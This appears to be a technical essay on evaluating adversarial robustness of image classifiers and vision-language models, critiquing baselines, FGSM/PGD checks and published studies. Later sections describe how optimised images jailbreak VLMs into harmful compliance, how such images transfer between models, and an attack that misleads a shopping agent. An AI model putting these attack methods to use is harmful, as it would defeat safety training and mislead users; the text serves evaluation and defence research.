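In all four releases, misleading gradients made the model look robust, which is called gradient masking. The three-pixel model from the beginning shows how masking affects each control. That model refused while its score was negative. Its score started at −0.9, and the correct FGSM step raised it to 0.06.

If the code returns the gradient with the wrong sign, FGSM moves the score to −1.86, and PGD ends at the same point. Both attacks fail, while coin-toss noise still succeeds in 12.5% of draws. If the gradient is zero, FGSM doesn't change the image. PGD stays at its random starting point, so it amounts to a single draw of uniform noise and succeeds about once in 5,500 attempts. An evaluator should therefore suspect a zero gradient if the model fails as often under FGSM as on clean images, and as often under PGD as under uniform noise.

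On a real network, where the loss is curved, a reversed gradient can also make PGD do worse than FGSM. Each extra step can lower the loss further when it should raise it, so accuracy rises with the number of steps. The Speech Commands figures follow this pattern, although Carlini traced the original fault to a poor gradient estimate, not specifically to a reversed sign.

Masking can also make FGSM less effective than PGD. When a network has learned to resist single steps, as in the catastrophic overfitting described earlier, the gradient may be misleading only near the clean image. FGSM then fails, while PGD moves away from that region and succeeds. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only attack. They add that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to serve as a strong test.

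FGSM can also beat PGD without any masking if the evaluator tests the perturbed inputs on another model. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) used a neural network to alter malware samples, then tested them on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. FGSM succeeded more often at every budget, and its best success rate was 52.89%, against 45.19% for PGD. PGD's perturbations were 21.4% smaller on average. PGD's extra steps fit the perturbation to the neural network's loss, which doesn't necessarily help against the forest.

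### The checks and the reasons for them

When an iterative attack does worse than a single-step attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for one input to find the error. The loss should move mostly in the intended direction, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

A white-box attack should also beat random noise of the correct norm, and the two are best compared item by item. Suppose PGD breaks 80 of 100 items and noise breaks 5. If all 5 are among the 20 that PGD missed, the attack needs improvement, even though its average is much higher.

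For this test, the checklist's summary recommends 10,000 or more random draws per example, while the main text suggests testing about a hundred examples with "a few hundred thousand random samples". If that total covers all the examples together, each gets only a few thousand draws. The main text also describes a different search, which starts with large perturbations and, after each error it finds, accepts only smaller ones.

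With independent draws, increasing the number from 10,000 to 300,000 makes little difference. For the linear score on a 224 × 224 image discussed above, the expected best shift rises from 1.2% to 1.5% of what FGSM achieves. Noise can expose a masked gradient only when errors lie very close to the image, so Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacks that estimate a direction from the model's outputs without using its gradients.

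An attack's success should rise with its budget, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. In Malik and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, accuracy on questions about text in photographs was 42.86% without an attack, 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255. The increase in accuracy between the two budgets is tiny, but it shows that the larger attack missed some errors it could have caused. A separate attack at 8/255 brought accuracy to 0%. This check doesn't apply to FGSM, which always takes the full step and can overshoot an error that a smaller step would have reached.

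With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) runs PGD on two VLMs with budgets up to 255/255, at which the attacker can replace the picture entirely. The guessing level for a VLM need not be near zero, since the language model may be able to answer from the question alone. Asking the same questions with a blank picture would measure that level. The clean accuracy of one of the models, Llama 3.2 Vision, differed between runs, at 42.8% and 41.6%, so a reversal of about a point between two attacks may be ordinary variation.

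If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not converged, and the lower rate understated the model's weakness. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on small or large photographs at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one grey level each, but they mention a case that needed a million. The number of steps needed also varies among attacks on VLMs. In *JECA^2* (2026), an attack on VLMs that detect manipulated images, success levelled off after about 60 steps, while *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) reports noticeable gains on LLaVA up to about 800.

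Running an attack to convergence doesn't help if it is optimised against the wrong model. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) proposes a defence for CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. It compares 10 steps of PGD with 100, but optimises every attack against the undefended model. The comparison can show that 10 steps were enough against plain CLIP, but it doesn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and includes it when computing the gradient.

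Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not pass them all.

### The shopping agent

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, tested two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL, as shopping agents. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. A program gave the model screenshots of a mock online shop and carried out its clicks. All the attacks altered a product image within a budget of 16/255. Each condition had 630 trials.

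The study ran PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. It also ran a CLIP-based attack, which pushed the image away from its original representation in four CLIP encoders and used no gradients from the target VLM.

| Condition | LLaVA-1.5: wrong purchases | Qwen2.5-VL: wrong purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| BIM | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 53.8% | 7.7% |
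| CLIP-based attack | 66.9% | 15.5% |

Paredes La Torre reports the last three rows as attack success rates and defines success as a purchase of the attacker's chosen product. But the rates equal 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they count every wrong purchase, including those the agent would have made without an attack. Subtracting the clean rate leaves an effect of 44.0 points for PGD on LLaVA and 6.0 on Qwen2.5-VL. In one of the study's examples, the agent was told to buy pants and chose a golf bag, although the attacker had altered a sweatshirt.

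The study includes neither random noise nor FGSM. Its results therefore can't show how many of the extra errors any disturbance of the product image would have caused, or whether repeated steps achieved more than one step would have. BIM and PGD differ by only 1.2 points on each model, well within the margin of error. Paredes La Torre takes this as a sign that the loss is relatively smooth around the clean image. But the two algorithms are nearly identical, and Carlini and colleagues give this pair as an example of attacks that add little to each other. If both had too few steps, for instance, both would produce a similar rate that was too low.

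One random start is also a weak test of whether the starting point matters. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) ran PGD from three random starts per image on several models, including CLIP, and attack success rates rose.

More seriously, the CLIP-based attack caused about twice as many wrong purchases as PGD on Qwen2.5-VL, even though an attack with full access to the target should beat one optimised on other models. For LLaVA the result is less surprising, because one of the four CLIP encoders is the same one that LLaVA-1.5 uses. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, so the white-box attacks on it probably missed many images that would have worked. The paper's claim that Qwen2.5-VL is much more robust therefore rests partly on white-box attacks that were weaker than the CLIP-based one.

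The shop page may be part of the problem, because the attacks altered a product image that the agent saw in a screenshot, where resizing could have removed fine patterns. The CLIP-based attack adjusted spatial frequencies instead of individual pixels and may have produced patterns that survived resizing better. Random noise placed in the same product image would have gone through the same processing.

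The description of BIM and PGD is also inconsistent. The printed formula subtracts the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, which would make a correct purchase more likely. An appendix uses the loss on the attacker's target, for which subtraction is correct. LLaVA's large drop suggests that the code followed the appendix, but a single minus sign made a large difference in Sabre's fourth release.

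Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL and two other VLMs with budgets of 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 grey levels. They set the upper limit where the attacks began to differ clearly in how much they damaged image descriptions. A worse description doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong purchase, but this is another reason to doubt that 16/255 is a small budget for this model.

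### Noise, FGSM and PGD on the same questions

Several recent studies compare an iterative attack with random noise but leave out FGSM. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) tested attacks meant to make four VLMs produce very long answers. Random noise barely changed answer length, while optimised images increased it. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested a model that controls a robot. The model's average failure rate was 24.25% under random noise and close to 100% under a six-step attack at 4/255. The study also varied the budget but increased the number of steps at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects.

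*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) includes Gaussian noise, FGSM and ten-step PGD in tests of robot-control models. For one model, though, it uses FGSM images from another model, on the assumption that PGD always beats FGSM on the same model. The comparison should check that assumption.

In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran all the controls on the same questions. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, a VLM that can crop the relevant part of an image and then answer from both the crop and the full picture. Each model answered with and without the cropping step, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the average accuracy over these four set-ups.

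| Task | Clean | Gaussian noise | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 67.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Receipts (SROIE) | 21.7% | 16.3% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 19.0% | 18.4% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| Photographs with text (TextCaps) | 59.4% | 51.6% | 37.6% | 40.4% | 18.8% |

On TextCaps, noise lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, FGSM by a further 14.0 and PGD by another 18.9. An appendix repeats most of the results and lists them under the highest of five severity levels. At that level, the noise had a standard deviation of 97 grey levels before clipping, while the attacks could change each value by at most 8. The noise was about twelve times as large as the FGSM perturbation but did less damage, which is strong evidence that the optimised pattern mattered.

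The results on the other tasks are less clear. In 7 of the 16 combinations of task and set-up, accuracy was higher under PGD than under FGSM. For VisCoT with cropping on receipts, it was 24% under PGD and 12% under FGSM. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The bird accuracies are all even numbers, which is consistent with a test of 50 questions. In a test of that size, a 10-point gap would be a difference of five answers.

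At least one reversal may be a mistake in the table. For VisCoT with cropping on birds, the main results give 64% under FGSM and 74% under PGD. The appendix gives 54% and 46% for what should be the same test, with PGD the stronger attack, as expected.

The attacks' starting point is another problem. Xu and colleagues used the attacks to increase the squared distance between the encoder's outputs for the altered and clean images. At the clean image this distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too. FGSM and BIM start there, so as printed they would return the clean image unchanged. Accuracy fell under both, so the code must have done something different. PGD starts from random noise and avoids the problem, which might explain why it lowered accuracy on TextCaps by 21.6 points more than BIM did with the same budget, step size and number of steps.

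Even a correctly working PGD attack could cause fewer wrong answers than FGSM here, because neither attack optimised for wrong answers. PGD might move the encoder's output further while leaving more of the receipt readable to the language model. Comparing the final distances would distinguish this from a faulty attack. If PGD moved the output further than FGSM did on the receipts, the optimisation worked and distance was a poor predictor of wrong answers.

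## CLIP under three kinds of noise and FGSM: a score that mixes the two

An evaluator subtracts the effect of noise from an attack's effect to find out how much the gradient contributes. *A Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Model Safety* (Rashid and Rivas, 2025) instead adds the two effects together. Rashid and Rivas wanted a single measure of vulnerability for public bodies that use AI in work such as disaster response and medical diagnostics, and developed it on CLIP.

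CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a penguin" and picking the closest. Because it chooses from a fixed list instead of writing an answer, it behaves like the image classifiers discussed earlier.

### From noise levels to a score

Rashid and Rivas used 300 photographs, about 1% of Caltech-256, a collection of pictures sorted by object. They added Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or uniform noise to each photograph and raised the noise level in steps of 0.01 until CLIP made its first error. In their Gaussian examples, CLIP mislabeled an airplane as a hotdog at 0.10, a penguin as a chimp at 0.56 and a telephone as a soda can at 0.75.

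They then averaged the results for each kind of noise into one "noise patch" and applied it to images that hadn't been used to make it, to test whether it could mislead CLIP. They used FGSM as the benchmark. The last column of the table shows the share of clean accuracy that each perturbation removed.

| Condition | Accuracy | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.00% | – |
| Gaussian patch | 67.54% | 28.9 |
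| Salt-and-pepper patch | 66.80% | 29.7 |
| Uniform patch | 66.56% | 29.9 |
| FGSM | 9.35% | 90.2 |

For Gaussian noise, the impact score is 100 × (95.00 − 67.54) / 95.00 = 28.9. The Vulnerability Score is a weighted average of the two kinds of impact:

V = w₁ · (noise impact) + w₂ · (FGSM impact)

Rashid and Rivas let the user choose the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. With equal weights and the Gaussian result, CLIP scores (28.9 + 90.2) / 2 = 59.5.

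They combine the two because they think existing measures often miss the joint impact of random noise and deliberate attacks. Users can give more weight to noise if they worry mainly about poor cameras, or to FGSM if they expect attackers. This is a reasonable way to add up two risks that matter to the user, but it discards what readers could have learned about the FGSM result from the noise result.

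### Three models with the same score

Two hypothetical models also have a clean accuracy of 95%. The first reverses CLIP's results under noise and FGSM, and the second is equally accurate under both.

| Model | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under FGSM | Vulnerability Score | FGSM impact minus noise impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.54% | 9.35% | 59.5 | +61.3 |
| Reversed | 9.35% | 67.54% | 59.5 | −61.3 |
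| Equal | 38.4% | 38.4% | 59.5 | 0 |

CLIP is robust to most of the noise but not to a step along the gradient. The reversed model is nearly useless on noisy pictures, and its FGSM result is suspicious. Either the noise was much larger than the FGSM step, or the attack wasn't working properly. For the equal model, FGSM apparently did no more damage than noise. A buyer who sees only the score of 59.5 can't tell which of these three problems a model has.

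No permitted choice of weights solves this, because subtracting the noise impact would require a negative w₁. The score rises when noise does more damage, even though less of the FGSM damage can then be attributed to the gradient. Depending on the weights, CLIP's score can be anything from 28.9 to 90.2, and CLIP counts as more vulnerable than the reversed model only if w₁ is below one half.

*EviSafe* (2026), a safety test for VLMs, reports its metrics separately for a similar reason. Its designers argue that weights chosen for a particular use would hide the trade-offs between models. Rashid and Rivas report the separate accuracies, so their readers can still do the subtraction. Readers couldn't do this if other evaluators published only the score.

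### How large was the noise?

Accuracy was 58.2 points lower under FGSM than under the Gaussian patch. By the matching rules given earlier, this difference measures the effect of the gradient's direction only if the two perturbations were the same size. Rashid and Rivas do not state the FGSM budget or the size of the finished patches.

The noise levels at which CLIP first made errors don't establish how strong the patch was. If a level is a standard deviation on a 0–1 scale, the examples range from about 26 to 191 grey levels. The paper describes averaging these levels, but it also calls the patch an average noise pattern, which would give a very different result. The five listed levels have a mean of 0.43, so new noise at that level would have a standard deviation of 110 grey levels. If 300 independent patterns of such strengths were averaged instead, they would largely cancel, leaving a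 standard deviation of about 7. Compared with an FGSM budget of 8/255, the patch would be far larger in the first case and slightly smaller in the second.

The patches also depend on CLIP's own errors, so they aren't strictly a noise baseline, which is a serious problem for comparing models. If another model tolerated twice as much noise on every image, its error levels would double, and so would the strength of its patch. Apart from the effects of clipping, it would lose about as much accuracy as CLIP and get the same noise impact score, despite being twice as robust. A fair comparison would give every model the same noise levels. The calibration may also explain why the three kinds of noise ended up within one point of each other, since the same rule set the strength of each.

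Stopping at the first error introduces another bias because each image gets many chances to fail. If every step uses a new random pattern and each pattern has a 1% chance of causing an error, 37% of images will fail within the first 46 steps, or by level 0.46. A single new pattern at that level would still cause an error only 1% of the time. The recorded levels can therefore be well below those at which noise usually causes errors.

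FGSM also had the advantage of computing a new perturbation for each image, while each patch had to work on all of them. This tailoring may account for part of the 58.2 points. To separate this effect, an evaluator could optimise one gradient pattern over many images and apply it unchanged to new ones, like the patch.

Rashid and Rivas didn't run PGD, although the general advice is not to rely on FGSM alone. The omission matters little for CLIP, because FGSM left only 9.35 points of accuracy for a stronger attack to remove. It would matter much more for the reversed model, whose 67.54% accuracy under FGSM could be due to gradient masking.

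### The gap at a known size

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), a later study, reports the missing sizes. It tests defences that alter an image before CLIP classifies it. The simplest adds uniform noise of up to 4/255. The study also applies this defence to clean images to check for side effects, which provides a noise baseline.

On Caltech-256, their version of CLIP classified 81.72% of clean images correctly and 81.25% of noisy ones. Ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy to 8.47%. The noise was larger than the attack in both L∞ and L2 norm, so size can't explain why accuracy fell by 73 points under the attack and only half a point under the noise.

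Xing and colleagues also ran PGD at 4/255, the same L∞ limit as the noise. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy was 61.51% on clean images, 61.61% with noise and 0.09% under PGD. The slight improvement with noise comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where noise raised accuracy from 42.59% to 53.24%. On the other 15 datasets, noise lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on average.

Larger noise does lower CLIP's accuracy. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports 37.92% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 under the most severe Gaussian noise in a standard test set. Xing and colleagues measured 81.18% on the same kind of images with their mild uniform noise. The versions of CLIP may differ, but the 43-point gap suggests that a noise result is of little use without the noise level.

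Rashid and Rivas's patches removed 27 to 28 points, so they were probably much stronger than noise of 4/255. Unless the FGSM budget was also large, FGSM did far more damage with a smaller perturbation. The gap is therefore good evidence that CLIP is much more sensitive to the gradient's direction than to random changes, although the figure of 58.2 points doesn't measure that sensitivity. The patches were also poor substitutes for FGSM, which was the paper's question about them.

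Rashid and Rivas could instead have computed a ratio for each of the 300 photographs, like the one Franceschi and colleagues used. They already had the noise level at which CLIP made its first error on each photograph and needed only the matching FGSM budget. For example, an image that fails at a noise level of 0.46 and an FGSM budget of 0.002 has a ratio of 230. These ratios need no weights, and evaluators can compare them between models if they define the levels the same way.

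### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision at budgets up to 255/255

By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports exact budgets but includes neither a noise baseline nor FGSM. It tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about everyday photographs from the VQA v2 dataset. The attack was untargeted PGD, with 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

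| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama lost at most 10.4 points of accuracy, at 4/255, while LLaVA lost up to 36.0. The study concludes that Llama was more robust in relative terms, particularly at large budgets. But Llama started from a much lower accuracy, well short of the 75.2% that Meta reports for the full dataset. The study attributes this mainly to its own set-up, such as the prompt format. Rashid and Rivas's impact score divides each loss by the clean accuracy, and by that measure Llama was more robust only at the two largest budgets. At 8/255, for example, Llama lost 22.9% of its clean accuracy and LLaVA lost 9.6%.

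A noise baseline is also most necessary at those large budgets. At 2/255, random noise would probably do little, since Malik and colleagues found that adding moderate noise to clean images barely affected a smaller LLaVA model. At 128/255 and above, an attacker can erase the picture completely. If the model then answers wrongly, the attack may have exploited a weakness in the model, or it may have destroyed information that a person would also need to answer.

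In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured how much heavy noise lowers accuracy without any attack. They replaced each image I with the mixture (1 − α)·I + α·(noise). At α = 0.5, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 4 to 8 points on three sets of questions. At α = 0.75, it fell by 8 to 22 points. If the noise consists of valid colour values, the mixture at α = 0.5 changes no colour value by more than half the 0–255 range, so it lies within the 128/255 budget.

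The questions and model size differ from those in the PGD study, so these losses can't be subtracted from LLaVA's 20-point loss at 128/255. They show that a substantial part of that loss might have occurred without a gradient. Some newer models are more sensitive to heavy noise. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 94% to 54% at α = 0.75, compared with 57% when it was given no image.

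Noise would also have helped check the attack, which seems to have been weak. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images from the same dataset, using 100 steps of a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy fell from 75.46% to 26.34% at 8/255, and a stronger combination of attacks reduced it to 0%. The 13B model has the same type of vision encoder but kept 79.0% accuracy at 8/255 and 51.4% when PGD could change the image without limit. Llama's accuracy was 5 points higher at 128/255 than at 4/255, another sign that the attack failed to find errors.

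The small number of steps may be one cause. Another may be the loss, since the study's formula for it includes the image and the question but not the answer. If the code computed the loss on the question's words, the attack did not directly optimize for a wrong answer. Lenient scoring may also have hidden some errors. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one, so "not sure" would match "no".

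Uniform noise or a plain grey image, tested at 128/255, could have confirmed that the attack was weak by bringing LLaVA's accuracy below 67.4%.

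## Jailbreak images: the starting image as a baseline, on the same model and on others

In a jailbreak test, a model fails when it complies with a harmful request. Models sometimes comply without any attack, so a compliance rate means little until the evaluator has repeated the same requests with the starting image, the one the optimisation began from.

### The panda and its altered versions

Qi and colleagues optimised their images on 66 derogatory sentences, of which 21 were about a gender, 28 about a race and 17 about humanity as a whole. They generated the sentences with LLaMA-1, an early language model without safety training. Each of the 5,000 PGD steps changed colour values by one grey level. The attacks with a budget started from the panda photograph, and the attack without one from random noise.

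A broader test on MiniGPT-4 used 40 harmful instructions, with ten answers to each instead of the 100 in the comparison described at the start. The researchers read every answer and counted those that contained the requested harmful content.

| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, unaltered | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
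| Budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Budget 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Budget 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions in the four categories. If those counts are right, MiniGPT-4 complied in about 40% of the 400 answers with the plain panda and in 67% with the 16/255 version. The alteration would then account for 27 points, so an attack success rate of 67% would greatly overstate its effect. The last category would have only 30 answers, so the fall from 73.3% to 53.3% between two budgets would be a difference of six answers.

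The panda baseline shows that MiniGPT-4 would have complied less often without the attack. It doesn't show that the optimisation was necessary, because random noise of the same size might also have weakened the refusals, for instance by making the input unlike those on which the language model had learned to refuse. None of Qi and colleagues' tables includes a noise image.

The attack without a budget actually started from a picture of random noise. Running the 40 instructions with that picture would have given a baseline for how often MiniGPT-4 complies when it sees only noise. The table instead compares the finished image with the panda, and those two pictures differ both in optimisation and in whether they show anything recognisable.

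For attacks with a limit on perturbation size, images saved during the run would help test the effect of size. With steps of one grey level, a perturbation can reach the 16/255 limit after 16 steps, long before the 5,000th. If the model still refused when given an early image with a perturbation near that limit, size alone could not explain its later compliance. But the early perturbation already follows the gradient, so a randomly rearranged copy of the final perturbation would be a cleaner control.

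### Compliance beyond the training sentences

The 66 sentences contain neither disinformation nor instructions for violence, yet compliance rose in both categories. Qi and colleagues also gave MiniGPT-4 1,000 prompts from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of the answers when the input image was the plain panda and 20.8% when it was the 16/255 image.

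These results show that the model wasn't merely repeating the sentences used for optimisation. They are weaker evidence that the optimisation caused the compliance, because compliance would also rise on subjects the sentences never mention if noise weakened refusals in general.

An effect concentrated on the subjects of the 66 sentences would be stronger evidence, because random noise contains no information about them. At 16/255, compliance rose by 35.3 points for identity attacks, which the sentences cover, and by 10.0 points for disinformation, which they don't. But it also rose by 29.9 points for violence and crime, which they don't cover either, about as much as for harm to humanity, which they do. The disinformation increase is about nine more harmful answers out of 90, which could be chance.

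In the study's text attack, which replaced the image with optimised text tokens, compliance rose to 58.5% for identity attacks but fell from 50.1% to 24.0% for violence and crime. This suggests that strange input in place of the image doesn't always weaken refusals. However, optimised tokens are a poor substitute for a panda image with noise added. The next section covers a test that did include noise.

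### Starting images on more than 40 models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) compared optimised images with their starting images on more than 40 open VLMs. They built 18 of these models by combining six language models with three vision set-ups, which let them change one component at a time. The optimisation ran for 50,000 steps, starting from either uniform random noise covering the full colour range or a single ordinary photograph.

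Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They tried two automatic safety classifiers but dropped them because their results often differed from the researchers' own judgement.

When the attack starts from noise, the starting image is a noise baseline. The score before the first step shows the effect of a meaningless picture, and any later change comes from the optimisation. The comparison tests whether any meaningless picture would work as well as the finished one, but it doesn't show what noise would do to a recognisable photograph such as the panda.

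The optimised image always jailbroke the attacked model, usually within 500 steps, whichever starting image the researchers used. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models one at a time and found little or no transfer to other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. They then optimised three images, each against a group of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

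They found partial transfer only between very similar models:

- **Extra training data.** Three models started from the same weights as the attacked model but trained on additional data. Their scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.
- **Later versions of the same model.** An image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the version after three passes. That version scored about 30% without an attack.
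- **Groups of close relatives.** An image optimised on eight closely related models scored near the maximum on a ninth, with one exception.

The exception was a model trained in two stages, which first update the projection between the encoder and the language model, and later the language model as well. No image transferred to this model, although it started from the same weights as the others. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer depends on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

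The scores are average ratings, not the percentage of requests the model complied with. If the rescaling was linear, a score of 40% corresponds to an average rating of 2.6 out of 5. The first two results both include a score of 40%, but this is a gain of 25 points for the model that scored 15% before the attack and 10 points for the one that scored 30%.

### A transfer rate of 40% with no transfer

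Suppose an evaluator optimises an image on model A and shows it to model B with 100 harmful requests. B complies with 40 of them, and the evaluator reports a transfer rate of 40%. A second run with the starting image gives these results:

| | Complies with optimised image | Refuses with optimised image |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies with starting image** | 30 | 10 |
| **Refuses with starting image** | 10 | 50 |

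B complied with 40 requests in each run, so the optimisation had no measurable effect on the total. In the second run, B answered ten requests it had refused in the first, but it also refused ten it had answered. Changes like these also occur between two runs with the same image if the model samples its answers at random. An evaluator who counted only the newly answered requests would report a 10% transfer rate, even though the total had not changed.

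The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±9 points, so a small effect is possible. But the result for B is much weaker evidence of transfer than a 15% rate on a model that complied with only two requests before.

Choosing among several images adds another bias. If four useless images each have a 40% chance of success on every request, the best of them will score about 45% on average over 100 requests. Qi and colleagues' summary of transfer reports only the best of four images for each pair of models. When images optimised on InstructBLIP were shown to LLaVA, the best one produced a toxicity rate of 20.6%, against 9.2% without an attack, and the other three produced rates between 6.6% and 10.1%. One image probably did transfer, but the three that the summary omits apparently didn't.

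Schaeffer and colleagues criticise a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues for not reporting how often the target models comply with harmful requests without an adversarial image. Niu and colleagues claimed that their jailbreak images transferred to several VLMs, with a success rate of about 25% on LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues found roughly the same rate on their own models without any adversarial image. They also repeated one of the published examples on LLaVA with no image at all, and the model gave nearly the same answer.

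The scoring differed too. Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so an image that made the model produce nonsense counted as a jailbreak.

### UltraBreak

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claimed to have found jailbreak images that do transfer to other models. Their method, UltraBreak, optimises a single image on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B in the main tests. It requires the image to keep working when moved, rotated or resized, and favours smooth patterns over fine-grained ones. The loss rewards answers close in meaning to the target text, whereas earlier attacks required the exact words.

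These constraints narrow the attack's search, which might help transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected that a 512 × 512 pixel image allows so many combinations of pixel values that an attack can find one that works on the attacked models and no others. The two studies are consistent, since Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that transfer was impossible.

Cui and colleagues report each target model's success rate without an attack, and one of their results is a real case much like the worked example. They used the method of Qi and colleagues to optimise an image on Qwen2-VL, then tested it on five other models with 315 harmful requests from the SafeBench set. The average success rate was 41.46% with this image and 40.57% without an attack.

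The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. The rate fell from 80.32% to 57.46% on LLaVA-v1.6 and rose from 46.03% to 67.62% on GLM-4.1V. Testing a noise image would have helped show whether these changes depended on the optimised pattern or would occur with any strange picture.

On Qwen2-VL, the rate fell from 18.41% to 0.95%, so this image failed as a jailbreak even on the model it was made for. One reason may be that derogatory text doesn't answer most of the requests. The result can't show whether a working image of this kind would transfer to other models.

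UltraBreak's own image averaged 71.05% on the same five models, about 30 points above the rate without an attack. On AdvBench, a set of more blatantly harmful requests, the average rose from 5.96% to 52.19%. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance. But UltraBreak also uses a text template that asks for a list of steps and specifies how the answer should begin, so the image may not account for all of the improvement.

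A test without the image helps to separate the two. Its rates differ so much from those without an attack that it presumably kept the template. These are the SafeBench results for four of the five models:

| Model | No attack | Text alone | Text and UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 51.11% | 72.70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29% | 12.38% | 60.32% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 80.32% | 92.06% | 88.25% |
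| GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 7.62% | 66.03% |

The AdvBench results for LLaVA-v1.6 show how misleading the wrong baseline can be. The model's rate was 21.35% without an attack, 91.15% with the text alone and 92.88% with both text and image. The full attack gained 71.5 points over no attack, but adding the image to the text accounted for only 1.7 of them.

For GLM-4.1V, the choice of baseline has the opposite effect. The image appears to add 20 points compared with no attack, but 58 compared with the text alone. Cui and colleagues also tested an image optimised on Qwen2-VL without the constraints meant to help transfer, and it reached 47.62% on GLM-4.1V. Most of the 58-point gain therefore appeared even without those constraints, which are UltraBreak's main improvement. A random picture with the same text might have had a similar effect, but Cui and colleagues don't report that test.

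The AdvBench results are better evidence that the image itself transfers. GLM-4.1V complied with 2.12% of requests with the text alone, 9.42% with the unconstrained image and 30.00% with the UltraBreak image. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 0.38%, 2.31% and 35.77%. The unconstrained image is a control because it was optimised on the same model as the UltraBreak image. It still had little effect on these two targets, so something about the constrained pattern must have mattered.

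Cui and colleagues describe shapes in that pattern that resemble text, and suggest that different VLMs respond to them because all have learned to read writing in images. Pixel noise lacks these smooth shapes, so it is a weak control. A better one would be an unoptimised image with similarly smooth shapes, shown with the same template.

The evidence for commercial models is weaker. Across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, the average success rate rose from 20.00% to 32.26%. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have been tested on about 50 requests. With so few, the increase on any single model could be due to chance, though the pooled increase probably isn't. There is no text-only result for these models, so the template may explain the whole increase.

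### Shared encoders and split images

A successful transfer also means less if the two models share the component under attack. Rashid and Dasu (2026) argue in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* that earlier attacks transfer poorly between architectures and that several published tests avoided this problem. One study tested only models from the LLaVA family, another used two models with the same CLIP encoder, and a third assumed that the attacked model and the target had identical encoders.

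The last two attacks alter an image until its internal representation matches a chosen target. A second model with the same encoder produces the same vectors before the projection, and much of the attack therefore carries over automatically. An attack optimised on the final answer also depends on the projection and the language model, which may be why Schaeffer and colleagues found no general transfer even between models with the same encoder.

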